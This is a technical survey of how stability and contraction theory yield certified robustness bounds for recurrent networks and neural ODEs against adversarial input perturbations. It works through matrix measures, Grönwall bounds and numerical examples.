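# Robustness certificates from the global stability of perturbed trajectories

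## Classifiers as dynamical systems, and how an input change becomes a deviation

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a classifier's input, up to a stated size, can change its label. Some classifiers, such as recurrent neural networks and neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), evolve an internal state over time and compute the label from the final state. In these models, a small change to the input makes the state follow a different path. Stability theory, which studies whether neighbouring solutions of a differential equation stay close, can limit the distance between the original path and the new one.

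The demand for proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model err. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of them to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time, and framed finding the alteration as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the phenomenon. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), an example crafted against one model often causes errors in others, so the weakness is probably not specific to one set of weights. More data has not removed it either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers vision models trained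 on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and finds that for CLIP models, which learn from images and text together, scale without quality control brings minimal benefit.

### Recurrent networks and neural ODEs

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes:

h(k+1) = F(h(k), x(k)), with h(0) fixed, and y(k) = g(h(k)).

Here x(k) is the input at step k, h(k) is the hidden state (a list of n numbers), and g is the readout, which turns the state into one score per class. In the standard version, F applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to a weighted sum of the old state and the new input, and the readout is linear. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) uses this version. A classifier of whole sequences usually needs only the last output.

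*Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) describes a network that takes 100 samples of a sine wave and classifies whether the period lies between 5 and 6. The network's state has two components, so each input traces a curve in the plane. All the curves start at the same point, and the label depends on the region where the curve ends. An attack that shifted each sample up or down by 0.15 changed the output for one signal from the correct label, at over 95% confidence, to the wrong label, at over 99%. Images can be treated the same way, and the paper does so by feeding handwritten digits to a recurrent network one row of 28 pixels at a time.

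For their analysis Deka and colleagues replace the recurrence with a differential equation,

dh/dt = f(h, x) = (1/Δ)(F(h, x) − h),

where Δ is a small positive constant. Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for such equations, moves the state along its current rate of change for a fixed time. One Euler step of length Δ gives back the recurrence exactly. The differential equation is still a different object from the network, though, and the difference can matter. Take a single neuron with F(h) = tanh(−2h) and no input, and start it at 0.01 and at −0.01. Under the recurrence the two states flip sign at every step and grow, until they sit about 1.9 apart. Under the differential equation both slide to zero. A stability proof for the continuous form therefore says nothing certain about the network until someone bounds the discretisation error or repeats the argument in discrete time.

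Neural ODEs go in the opposite direction, from a layered network to a differential equation. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) starts with residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The next state is h + f(h, θ), where θ denotes the layer's parameters. This is an Euler step of length one, and with more layers and shorter steps the limit is dh/dt = f(h, t, θ). The input sets h(0), a numerical solver carries the state to a final time T, and the output is computed from h(T). On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the model had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters. The differential equation defines the model, but a computer still runs a discretised version of it. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting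 regularization*, discretise before training, so that each Euler step becomes a layer.

### Where the input enters

How much an attacker can do depends on where the input enters the dynamics. In a plain neural ODE, an input layer maps the image x to the initial state z(0), and nothing external affects the trajectory after that. *Neural Rough Differential Equations for Long Time Series* (2020) notes that such a model has no direct way to adjust its path to later observations. A disturbance, the change δ to the input, can therefore only shift z(0). The size of the shift depends on the input layer, which may amplify δ. Zakwan and colleagues exclude the input and output layers from their stability analysis, so their bound applies to distances between states, and a bound in terms of pixels needs a further factor for the input layer.

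A recurrent network instead takes its input as a signal that arrives over time. The attacker can choose a new δ(k) at every step, and can base the choice on the state the network has reached, as the attacks of Deka and colleagues do. The continuous counterpart is the neural controlled differential equation, which the *Comprehensive Review of Neural Differential Equations for Time Series Analysis* (2025) writes as

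z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) dX(s),

with X the path that the data trace out. For classifying a whole series, the readout acts on the final state, as *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) sets out. There is a trap in this form. The state responds to changes in X, so a disturbance enters through its rate of change, and a low but rapidly wobbling δ can push hard at any given instant. A limit on its height alone does not limit that push.

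The input can also stay in the equation as a constant. In *Dissecting Neural ODEs*, Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020) write the general model as dz/ds = f(s, x, z) with z(0) = h(x). They call the model "data-controlled" when f depends on x, so that each input selects its own vector field, or rule for how states move. This makes the model more expressive. In one dimension, two trajectories of a single vector field cannot cross, so a plain neural ODE cannot learn the map from x to −x, but a data-controlled one can approximate it as closely as desired. Because x stays in f, a perturbation δ that the attacker chooses once acts throughout the trajectory.

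Implicit networks, or equilibrium networks, belong here too. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) defines the state as the solution of x = F(x, u) for a constant input u, and bounds how far that solution moves when u changes.

A constant disturbance is a special case of a time-varying one, so a proof that covers every signal whose size stays below some limit at each instant also covers constant disturbances below that limit. A proof for constant disturbances does not necessarily cover time-varying ones, because an attacker who can vary δ may choose when to apply each change.

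### Subtracting the two trajectories

Let h₁(t) be the nominal trajectory, which the state follows under the clean input x(t), and h₂(t) the perturbed trajectory, which it follows under x(t) + δ(t). The deviation is e(t) = h₂(t) − h₁(t). Its rate of change is the difference of the two right-hand sides, f(h₂, x + δ) − f(h₁, x). Deka and colleagues add and subtract f(h₂, x), which splits the difference in two:

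e' = [f(h₂, x) − f(h₁, x)] + [f(h₂, x + δ) − f(h₂, x)].

In the left bracket only the state differs, and in the right bracket only the input. For a function of one variable, the difference between its values at two points equals its average slope between them times the distance. The same holds in many dimensions if the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, takes the place of the slope. This gives the deviation equation

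e' = A(t, e) e + B(t, e, δ) δ,

A(t, e) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h)(h₁ + λe, x) dλ,

B(t, e, δ) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x)(h₁ + e, x + λδ) dλ.

The matrix A averages the sensitivity of the dynamics to the state along the straight line from the nominal state to the perturbed one. B averages the sensitivity to the input along the line from the clean input to the disturbed one. A therefore determines how an existing deviation evolves, and B determines how strongly the disturbance creates a new one.

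This derivation is exact, even when δ is large, provided f has continuous derivatives, as tanh networks do. However, A and B depend on the unknown e and δ, so the equation looks linear but can't be solved as a linear equation. A proof has to bound A and B over all the values they might take, then use those bounds to limit the deviation's growth.

For a single neuron, let f(h, x) = tanh(uh + wx) − h, with positive weights u and w. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so A lies between −1 and u − 1, and B between 0 and w. With u = 0.5, A never rises above −0.5, and any gap shrinks unless the disturbance keeps renewing it. With u = 3, A can come close to 2 while both states are near zero and the input is small, so a gap opened by a momentary disturbance can keep widening after the disturbance ends. Subtracting two runs of the original recurrence gives e(k+1) = A e(k) + B δ(k), where A and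 B now average the derivatives of F. A single neuron's gap then shrinks by itself when A lies between −1 and 1, rather than when A is negative.

If the attacker can disturb only a running input, both trajectories start from the same fixed h(0), and e(0) = 0. At that moment the term A e vanishes, and only the disturbance can separate the two paths. The other routes give other starting points:

| Where the input enters | Deviation at time zero | What drives it afterwards |
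|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The displacement of the starting state | Nothing external: e' = A e |
| Running signal | Zero | δ(t), free to change at every instant |
| Constant parameter | Zero, unless the input also sets the starting state | The same δ throughout |

Real systems can combine these cases. Hamelbeck and Schiffer treat the initial state as one of the inputs that may be wrong, because some controllers restart their network so often that an initial error has no time to fade.

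### Sizes, margins and certificates

The size of a disturbance depends on the choice of norm, a rule that assigns a length to a vector. The 2-norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the infinity-norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 gives a disturbance with infinity-norm 0.1 and 2-norm 2.8. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that a network can look insensitive in the 2-norm and still react strongly to tiny changes spread over all the entries. For signals, one must also choose how to measure size over time. A limit of 0.15 on each of 100 scalar samples allows the whole sequence a 2-norm of up to 1.5.

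A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number L such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The margin of a classifier at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, and the label stays the same as long as this difference stays positive. A certified radius is a disturbance size below which the label of a given input provably cannot change. In *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) use the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L to derive a certified radius of m/(2L) in the 2-norm.

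A certificate covers every disturbance in a specified set, including those no one has thought of. Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, since it shows only that one search failed to find a harmful disturbance. Brau and colleagues describe a long series of defences that held against known attacks but failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) points out that exhaustive testing is infeasible. Even if each pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image can only keep its grey level or move one level up or down, there are more than 10³⁷⁰ variants.

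A certificate establishes that a label is stable, but a confidently wrong label can be as stable as a right one. Failure to certify does not prove that a harmful disturbance exists, because the bound may be loose. Loose bounds are a particular problem in recurrent networks. Many verifiers replace each nonlinearity with a simpler envelope around it, and Lin and Hong (2026) explain in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* that the resulting errors can pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time. Stability theory offers a way to show that earlier errors fade. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) defines a stable system as one in which trajectories from nearby inputs stay close throughout propagation, and links this property to adversarial classification.

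Certifying a classifier of this kind requires bounding how far a disturbance of a given size can move the state, and determining whether a move of that size can change the label. Each component of a tanh network's state stays between −1 and 1, so no component of the deviation can exceed 2, for any input and any starting state in that range. This bound is usually far too loose to certify a label. Whether the label changes also depends on the direction of the deviation. With a linear readout, the gap between two class scores changes only through the part of the deviation that lies along the difference of their weight vectors, so a small deviation in that direction can change the label even when a larger one in another direction does not.

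## Proofs that bound the deviation over time

Worst-case limits on the matrices A and B are enough to bound the deviation e in the equation e' = A e + B δ. If a proof uses only the sizes of A and B, the bound grows exponentially over time, even for a network whose trajectories converge. Accounting for whether A brings trajectories closer together can reduce the bound from more than 1,000 to 0.1.

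Those two numbers come from a small network with two state components and one scalar input:

h' = −h + tanh(Uh + Wx),

where U has rows (0.3, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.4), and W = (1, 0.5). The clean and perturbed trajectories start at the same state, and the attacker may change x by at most 0.05 at any moment. Since the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, A has the form −I + DU and B has the form DW. Here I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of two slopes p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1. The slopes in A may differ from those in B. Sizes are infinity-norms unless another norm is named.

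### Grönwall's inequality

The norm of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Suppose that ‖A‖ ≤ L, ‖B‖ ≤ b and ‖δ‖ ≤ d at all times. Integrating the deviation equation and taking norms gives

‖e(t)‖ ≤ ‖e(0)‖ + ∫₀ᵗ (L‖e(s)‖ + b d) ds.

The unknown deviation still stands on both sides. Grönwall's inequality, which dates from 1919, removes it from the right. Call the whole right-hand side v(t). Its derivative is L‖e‖ + bd, which is at most Lv + bd. Multiplying by exp(−Lt) turns this into a statement about the derivative of exp(−Lt)v, and integrating that gives

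‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(Lt) ‖e(0)‖ + (b/L) d (exp(Lt) − 1).

In the example, the absolute values in the two rows of A add up to 1 − 0.1p₁ and 1 − 0.3p₂, so L = 1. No entry of B exceeds 1, so b = 1. States that start within [−1, 1] stay there, because the term −h outweighs tanh at either edge, so the deviation between them never exceeds 2. Grönwall's bound passes 2 at about t = 3.7 and is useless after that. At t = 10 it is 0.05 × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 1,101.

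A norm discards signs, so e' = e and e' = −e both have L = 1, and a bound that depends only on L must allow for the exponential growth of the first. *Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) states the inequality for neural ODEs with a constant C ≥ 0 and uses orthogonal layers to keep C small. This slows the growth of the bound, but exp(Ct) is never below 1, so the inequality cannot prove that a deviation shrinks, whatever the weights.

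### The matrix measure

A small Euler step of length h multiplies the deviation by I + hA. The matrix measure is the rate at which the largest stretch factor of that step departs from 1:

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h, as h falls to 0.

For a single number a, the quantity |1 + ha| equals 1 + ha once h is small, so μ(a) = a, sign included. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced the idea independently in 1958, to estimate errors in the numerical solution of differential equations. For an n × n matrix with entries aᵢⱼ, the three common norms give:

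- 1-norm: μ₁(A) is the largest value over columns j of aⱼⱼ + Σ |aᵢⱼ|, summing over i ≠ j.
- 2-norm: μ₂(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2.
- Infinity-norm: μ∞(A) is the largest value over rows i of aᵢᵢ + Σ |aᵢⱼ|, summing over j ≠ i.

The infinity-norm formula follows from the definition. Row i of I + hA has absolute sum |1 + haᵢᵢ| + hΣ|aᵢⱼ|, and for small h the first term equals 1 + haᵢᵢ. The formula therefore keeps the signs of the diagonal entries but uses the absolute values of the others. A strongly negative diagonal, meaning that each component decays by itself, can then outweigh the coupling.

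The matrix measure controls growth through a short argument. Over a small time h the deviation equation without a disturbance gives e(t + h) = (I + hA)e(t) plus an error that vanishes faster than h. Take norms, subtract ‖e(t)‖, divide by h and let h go to zero. The result is that ‖e‖ grows at a rate of at most μ(A)‖e‖. (The rate is a right-hand derivative, since a norm can have corners.) Integrating gives the upper half of Coppel's inequality:

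exp(−∫₀ᵗ μ(−A(s)) ds) ‖e(0)‖ ≤ ‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(∫₀ᵗ μ(A(s)) ds) ‖e(0)‖.

The lower bound on ‖e(t)‖ comes from running time backwards. The reversed path obeys the same kind of equation with −A in place of A, so the upper bound applies to it and limits ‖e(0)‖ in terms of ‖e(t)‖. Rearranging that inequality gives the lower bound.

In the example, the rows of A give −1 + 0.5p₁ and −1 + 0.5p₂, so μ∞(A) is at most −0.5 whatever the slopes are. The same calculation for −A gives at most 1. If the attacker displaces the starting state by 0.1 and then does nothing, the deviation at t = 10 lies between 0.1e⁻¹⁰, about 0.0000045, and 0.1e⁻⁵, about 0.0007. Only the upper bound is useful for a certificate. The lower bound shows that the deviation never reaches zero.

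### Adding the disturbance

Assume now that μ(A) ≤ −c for some c > 0, and that ‖B‖ ≤ b and ‖δ‖ ≤ d as before. The same small-step argument, with the extra term Bδ, shows that ‖e‖ changes at a rate of at most −c‖e‖ + bd. Multiplying by exp(ct) and integrating yields

‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(−ct) ‖e(0)‖ + (b/c) d (1 − exp(−ct)).

One part of the bound comes from the initial displacement, which decays at rate c. The other comes from the disturbance, which adds deviation at a rate of up to bd, while contraction reduces the deviation at a rate proportional to its current size. At the maximum disturbance, these two rates balance when the deviation reaches bd/c, so two trajectories with a common start never get further apart than that, however long the attack lasts.

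With c = 0.5, b = 1 and d = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.1.

| Time t | Grönwall bound | Matrix-measure bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 1,101 | 0.099 |

The upper bound is also fairly close to what an attacker can achieve. With x = 0, the network rests at h = 0, and a constant disturbance of 0.05 moves its resting point to about (0.079, 0.028).

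The bound μ(A) ≤ −c holds if the Jacobian's matrix measure is at most −c at every state, because A is an average of Jacobians and the matrix measure of an average is at most the average of the matrix measures. The argument does not depend on which trajectory is clean, so it applies to any pair of solutions.

The proof concerns the differential equation, but the discrete version is just as short for this network. For the recurrence h(k+1) = tanh(Uh(k) + Wx(k)), the deviation obeys e(k+1) = DUe(k) + DWδ(k), where the slopes in D may again differ between the two terms. The norm of DU is at most 0.5, so each step at least halves the old deviation and adds at most 0.05. The deviation therefore never exceeds 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.1, the same bound as before.

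If the best available upper bound on μ(A) is a positive number m, the formula still holds with c = −m. The resulting deviation bound grows exponentially, like Grönwall's, but usually more slowly because μ(A) never exceeds ‖A‖. It may still be useful for a classifier that stops at a fixed time T.

### How the norm changes the verdict

The true solutions do not depend on the norm, but the guarantee does. For the example network:

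| Norm | Worst matrix measure | Input gain b | Ceiling on the deviation | Shift under a constant 0.05, from rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| 2-norm | −0.579 | 1.118 | 0.097 | 0.084 |
| Infinity-norm | −0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.079 |

No component of the deviation can exceed the deviation's 2-norm. The 2-norm calculation therefore limits each component to 0.097, which is slightly tighter than the bound from the infinity-norm calculation.

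Here the network contracts in all three norms. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, give a matrix for which the norms lead to different conclusions, with rows (−1, −1) and (2, −1). Its 2-norm measure is −0.5, but its 1-norm and infinity-norm measures are both +1. The off-diagonal entries have opposite signs, so they largely rotate the deviation, and they mostly cancel in the symmetric part, which determines the 2-norm measure. They don't cancel in the other two measures, because those formulas take absolute values first. Conversely, a matrix with rows (−10, 9) and (0, −1) has an infinity-norm measure of −1 and a 2-norm measure of about +0.86.

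Rescaling the state's components before measuring sometimes helps. Davydov and colleagues show that the best weights for the 1-norm or infinity-norm can be found by bisection, solving a linear program at each step. The 2-norm requires a semidefinite program at each step, which takes more computation. They also show that the best value rescaling can achieve in the 1-norm or infinity-norm equals the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the matrix after its off-diagonal entries are replaced by their absolute values. For the matrix that rotates, this is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so no weighting of either norm can prove contraction.

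A faster guaranteed rate can come with a looser bound on the deviation. Doubling the weight of the second component in the 1-norm improves the example's rate from 0.4 to 0.5, but it also raises the input gain to 2, so the guarantee becomes |e₁| + 2|e₂| ≤ 0.2. The resulting bound on the first component is 0.2, compared with 0.188 in the unweighted norm.

Eigenvalues alone cannot bound the deviation when the matrix changes over time, although using them would avoid the choice of norm. *Matrix Measure Flows* (2022) states that the largest real part of the eigenvalues is at most the matrix measure, which is at most the matrix norm, so eigenvalues would give the most optimistic rate of the three. But suppose A alternates, one unit of time each, between a matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1) and one with rows (−1, 0) and (4, −1). Both have −1 as their only eigenvalue, but some deviations grow by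 a factor of about 2.4 in every two units of time. In *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*, Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) reject an eigenvalue test for neural ODEs because the activation slopes, and therefore the matrix, change as the state moves.

### Limits on the total disturbance

A limit on the peak of δ allows the attacker to push at full strength forever. An attacker might instead have a budget S for the total, ∫‖δ(t)‖ dt, and be free to spend it in a short burst. Starting from e(0) = 0, the rate inequality for ‖e‖ integrates to

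‖e(t)‖ ≤ b ∫₀ᵗ exp(−c(t − s)) ‖δ(s)‖ ds ≤ bS.

The contraction rate no longer appears in the final bound. It determines how fast the effect of a perturbation decays, and an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget just before the label is read leaves no time for that decay.

Neither the peak bound nor the budget bound is always tighter. In the example, a disturbance of 0.05 held for ten units of time has a total of 0.5, so the budget bound is 0.5 and the peak bound is 0.1. For a burst of height 1 lasting 0.05 units, the total and the budget bound are both 0.05, while the peak bound is 2. If the disturbance has both a peak limit d and a total limit S, the worst case is a disturbance at full strength during the last S/d units of time, which gives a bound of (b/c) d (1 − exp(−cS/d)). In the example, this is 0.039 when d = S = 0.05.

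Sharifnassab and Golestani (2019) study a stricter condition in *When do Trajectories have Bounded Sensitivity to Cumulative Perturbations?* They add a disturbance u(t) to the right-hand side of a differential equation. The system has bounded sensitivity if the trajectory's deviation is at most a fixed multiple of the largest magnitude that the running integral ∫u reaches. Pushes in opposite directions cancel in this integral. For random noise, it typically grows like √t, while the integral of ‖u‖ grows like t.

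Stability does not guarantee bounded sensitivity. The linear system x' = (−x₂, x₁) rotates every state around the origin and preserves Euclidean distances. Sharifnassab and Golestani perturb it with a vector of length 1 that rotates in step with the state. The running integral of the perturbation never exceeds 2 in length, but the perturbed trajectory spirals outwards and is a distance t from the original after time t. They prove that a linear system has bounded sensitivity if and only if all its unperturbed trajectories stay bounded and none is a closed orbit. They also construct a nonlinear system that follows the negative gradient of a strictly convex function and still has unbounded sensitivity.

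Strict contraction restores the property if ‖A‖ ≤ L also holds. The proof uses w, the deviation minus the running integral of u. This w satisfies w' = Aw + A∫u, where the disturbance appears only through its integral. Because ‖A‖ ≤ L, the earlier bound applies to w with L as the input gain. Adding the running integral back shows that the deviation is at most 1 + L/c times the largest running integral. This factor is 3 for the example network.

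This result is relevant to models that respond to changes in their input, such as neural controlled differential equations. The running integral of the rate of change of a disturbance δ is δ minus its starting value. If the rate is simply added to the state's dynamics, a bound on the size of δ is therefore sufficient, however fast δ varies. In general, though, the rate is multiplied by a matrix that depends on the state, so changes that cancel in δ may not cancel in their effect on the state. The example network has the same complication, because the slopes of tanh multiply its disturbance.

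### The worst case over activation slopes

Two rows of numbers settled the example. A trained neural ODE has many more components, and often no decay term −h to help. Guglielmi and colleagues study x' = σ(Ax + b), where A is now the weight matrix, b a bias and σ an activation function applied to each component. The deviation between two solutions obeys e' = DAe, with the activation slopes on the diagonal of D. If all slopes lie between m and 1, the quantity to compute is

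μ* = the largest μ₂(DA) over all diagonal D with entries in [m, 1].

The deviation then satisfies ‖e(T)‖ ≤ exp(μ*T) ‖e(0)‖. This inequality can guarantee contraction only if m, the minimum slope of the activation, is positive, because m = 0 allows D = 0, which gives a matrix measure of zero. Guglielmi and colleagues use a smoothed activation whose slope never falls below 0.1.

For the infinity-norm, Davydov and colleagues prove that the maximum occurs either with every slope at its lowest value or with every slope at its highest, so only two matrices need to be checked, whatever the network's size. The 2-norm has no such shortcut. The matrix measure is a convex function, so the maximum occurs at a corner, where each slope is either m or 1, but a network with 64 components has 2⁶⁴ corners, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

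Guglielmi and colleagues instead approach a maximum iteratively. For the current D, they compute the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA and its unit eigenvector v, and set z = Av. The eigenvalue changes with the i-th slope at the rate vᵢzᵢ. The algorithm raises the slopes for which this product is positive and lowers those for which it is negative, holding each slope fixed once it reaches m or 1. It stops when no permitted change increases the eigenvalue. An outer loop then adjusts m by Newton's method to find the smallest m for which the system is still contractive, which took about five steps on average in their experiments.

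Their small examples show how demanding the condition is. The matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (2, −3) has a 2-norm measure of −0.92 when all activation slopes are 1. With slopes m and 1, the symmetric part has diagonal entries −2m and −3 and off-diagonal entries (m + 2)/2. Its determinant is zero when m² − 20m + 4 = 0, whose smaller root is m = 10 − 4√6, about 0.202. The proof of contraction fails when m is below this value. For a 3 × 3 matrix with measure −0.21, the minimum slope is 0.80, so the activation function has to be almost linear.

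If the weights change over time, the exponent becomes the integral of the worst measure at each instant. In one such example, the bound on the growth factor falls from 3.48 with m = 0.01 to 1.94 with m = 0.2 and 0.87 with m = 0.5. Guglielmi and colleagues note that the bound is sharp only if some trajectory has the worst slopes at every moment, and such a trajectory may not exist.

In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) allow the deviation to grow somewhat, because strict contraction can reduce accuracy. They look for the smallest change to the weight matrix that lowers μ* to a chosen target exponent, measuring the change by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each trial change needs a new set of worst slopes. To find it quickly, they start from the old slopes and switch each one to 1 or m according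 to the sign of its gradient, repeating until no slope changes. In their experiments this took at most 20 rounds. The full calculation took a few seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix and several minutes for a 1000 × 1000 one.

Climbing can end at a local maximum that underestimates μ*, so its result alone doesn't prove a bound. Guglielmi and colleagues give a 3 × 3 matrix that has local maxima of 1.14, 0.88 and 0.82 when m = 0.2. A search that ended at the lowest would give a growth factor of 2.3 per unit of time, when the valid bound is 3.1. One can check all eight corners with three components, but there are too many to check with 64. The infinity-norm formula immediately gives a rigorous value of 4 for the same matrix, but this allows deviations to grow about 55-fold per unit of time.

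## Proofs that hold from every initial condition

The deviation has a decaying bound if μ(A) ≤ −c, where A is the average of the Jacobian between the clean and perturbed states and the matrix measure μ limits how fast the deviation can grow. If this condition holds at every state, the bound covers every initial condition, and mathematicians call the result global. They also use "global" for other properties, including some that a classifier can have and still be easy to attack.

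### Three meanings of "global"

A bound may hold from every initial condition, for all future time, or for every nominal input (every clean signal an attacker might perturb). A bound can have one of these properties without the others.

In the system x' = x + u, two solutions that start together and whose inputs differ by at most ε are at most ε(eᵗ − 1) apart at time t. This bound holds from every initial condition and for every nominal input, but the deviation can grow without limit over time. A classifier that stops at t = 1 could still use the bound, because the factor eᵗ − 1 is then only about 1.7.

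The system x' = x − x³ + u has stable resting states at −1 and 1 when u = 0. Suppose the state starts at 0.8 or above and both inputs stay between −0.28 and 0.28. The state then never falls below 0.8, and the derivative of x − x³ is at most −0.92 there. Two solutions with a common start, whose inputs differ by at most ε, therefore stay within ε/0.92 of each other forever. This bound holds only for some starts and some inputs.

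The effect of a disturbance can depend on the nominal input, as in the single neuron h' = tanh(3h + x) − h. Under a constant nominal input of 5, the argument of tanh is at least 2 for every state between −1 and 1, and the curve is almost flat there. Trajectories from all starting states in that range converge, and a disturbance of 0.1 never moves the state by more than about 0.011. If the nominal input is 0 and the neuron starts at h = 0, it stays there unless disturbed, but even a brief, tiny disturbance sends it to about 0.995 or −0.995.

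In a plain neural ODE, the image sets the initial state, so a bound that holds from every initial condition also covers every clean image. A recurrent network always starts from the same h(0), so a proof must cover its inputs separately. Other initial states still matter, because an early disturbance changes the state from which the network processes the rest of the sequence. A bound for all future time is necessary only if sequences can be arbitrarily long.

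### Comparing two arbitrary solutions

Since we can't check every initial condition one by one, we can instead bound the distance D(t) between two arbitrary solutions x(t) and y(t) under the same input. If D' ≤ −cD for some constant c > 0, wherever the two states are, then D(t) ≤ exp(−ct) D(0) for every pair of solutions. So if one solution stays within a distance R of the origin, any other is within R + exp(−ct) D(0) of the origin at time t, and this bound approaches R as t grows.

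The usual way to prove stability is to construct a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along trajectories. Aminzare and Sontag (2014), in *Contraction methods for nonlinear systems*, note that this often requires knowing beforehand where the trajectories end up, whereas comparing two solutions does not.

If all pairs of solutions approach each other at an exponential rate, the system is contracting. Aminzare and Sontag state the central theorem as follows. Let V be a convex region, and suppose that the Jacobian J(x, t) satisfies μ(J(x, t)) ≤ −c for every x in V and every t ≥ 0. Then any two solutions that remain in V satisfy

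‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ exp(−ct) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

The proof applies the deviation equation with no disturbance, where A is the average of the Jacobian along the line segment between the two states. Because V is convex, the segment lies inside it, so μ(A) ≤ −c. Coppel's inequality then shows that the distance between the two solutions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). For the theorem to cover every initial condition in V, V must also be forward-invariant, meaning that no solution leaves it.

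The system x' = x − x³ shows why the shape of the region matters. Let V consist of all states with x ≤ −0.6 or x ≥ 0.6. The derivative of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is at most −0.08 throughout V, and no solution that starts in V leaves it. Yet the constant solutions at −1 and 1 stay 2 apart. The line segment between them crosses the gap between −0.6 and 0.6, where the derivative rises to +1.

The result is weaker if the region is connected but not convex. In *Notes on stable learning with piecewise-linear basis functions*, Lohmiller, Gassert and Slotine (2018) consider a path between two trajectories. If every short piece of the path shrinks at rate c, the whole path does too, so the distance between the endpoints is at most exp(−ct) times the path's original length. That length can be much greater than the straight-line distance if the path has to bend around a hole. Lohmiller and colleagues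 state their theorem for an invariant set and do not mention convexity, but the two-piece example shows that the set must at least be connected.

The two-component tanh network from the previous section meets the conditions. Its matrix measure is at most −0.5 at every state and under every input, so V can be the whole plane, and its deviation bound is global in all three senses.

A contracting system can have at most one equilibrium. Aminzare and Sontag also prove that if the input repeats with period T and V is closed, all solutions approach a single periodic orbit. Moving every state forward by one period shrinks all distances by a factor of exp(−cT), so by Banach's fixed-point theorem exactly one state returns to itself after one period.

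Aminzare and Sontag trace the basic idea to work by D. C. Lewis in the 1940s, long before its use in machine learning. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, list eight identical or closely related versions of the condition, most under different names. They also note that Euler's method preserves contraction if its step length is suitable. This explains the neuron with F(h) = tanh(−2h), whose differential equation settles while its recurrence oscillates. The slope of tanh(−2h) − h lies between −3 and −1, so an Euler step of length τ is sure to shrink every gap only if τ is below 2/3, and the recurrence takes a step of length 1.

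Trajectories can converge even when a system fails the test. *Contraction After Small Transients* (2015) gives examples of systems that do not contract in any norm but whose trajectories converge after a small transient.

### One resting state or two

In x' = −x + u, the difference e between two solutions under the same input obeys e' = −e, so all solutions converge to each other, wherever they start. If the inputs differ by at most ε, the solutions end up at most ε apart.

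The system x' = x − x³ + u behaves very differently, although −1 and 1 are both locally stable because the derivative of x − x³ is −2 at each. Between −1 and 0, the term x − x³ pulls the state back towards −1. This pull is strongest at x = −1/√3 (about −0.577), where it reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. A constant input above that value overcomes the pull throughout the interval and drives the state past 0.

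| Constant input u | Final shift of x' = −x + u, from 0 | Final shift of x' = x − x³ + u, from −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.39 | 0.39 | 2.16 |

For disturbances up to 0.38, the two-well system moves less than the linear one, so an experiment limited to small disturbances would make the two-well system look more robust.

If the sign of the state determines the label, crossing zero changes it. With u = 0.4 the crossing takes about 17 units of time, because near −0.577 the input exceeds the pull by only 0.015. A classifier that read the state at t = 10 would still give the original label. With u = 1 the crossing takes about 1.4 units. Once the state has crossed zero, the attacker can stop, and the state continues to 1 by itself. The effect of the disturbance is therefore permanent, whereas in a contracting system it would fade after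 the disturbance ended.

A time-varying input of size at most 0.38 cannot push a state from −1 past about −0.63. If the limit is above 0.385, an attacker can drive the state back and forth between the two wells. Colonius and Kliemann study this kind of transition in general, and connect the loss of an attractor under perturbation with a qualitative change in where the input can steer the system.

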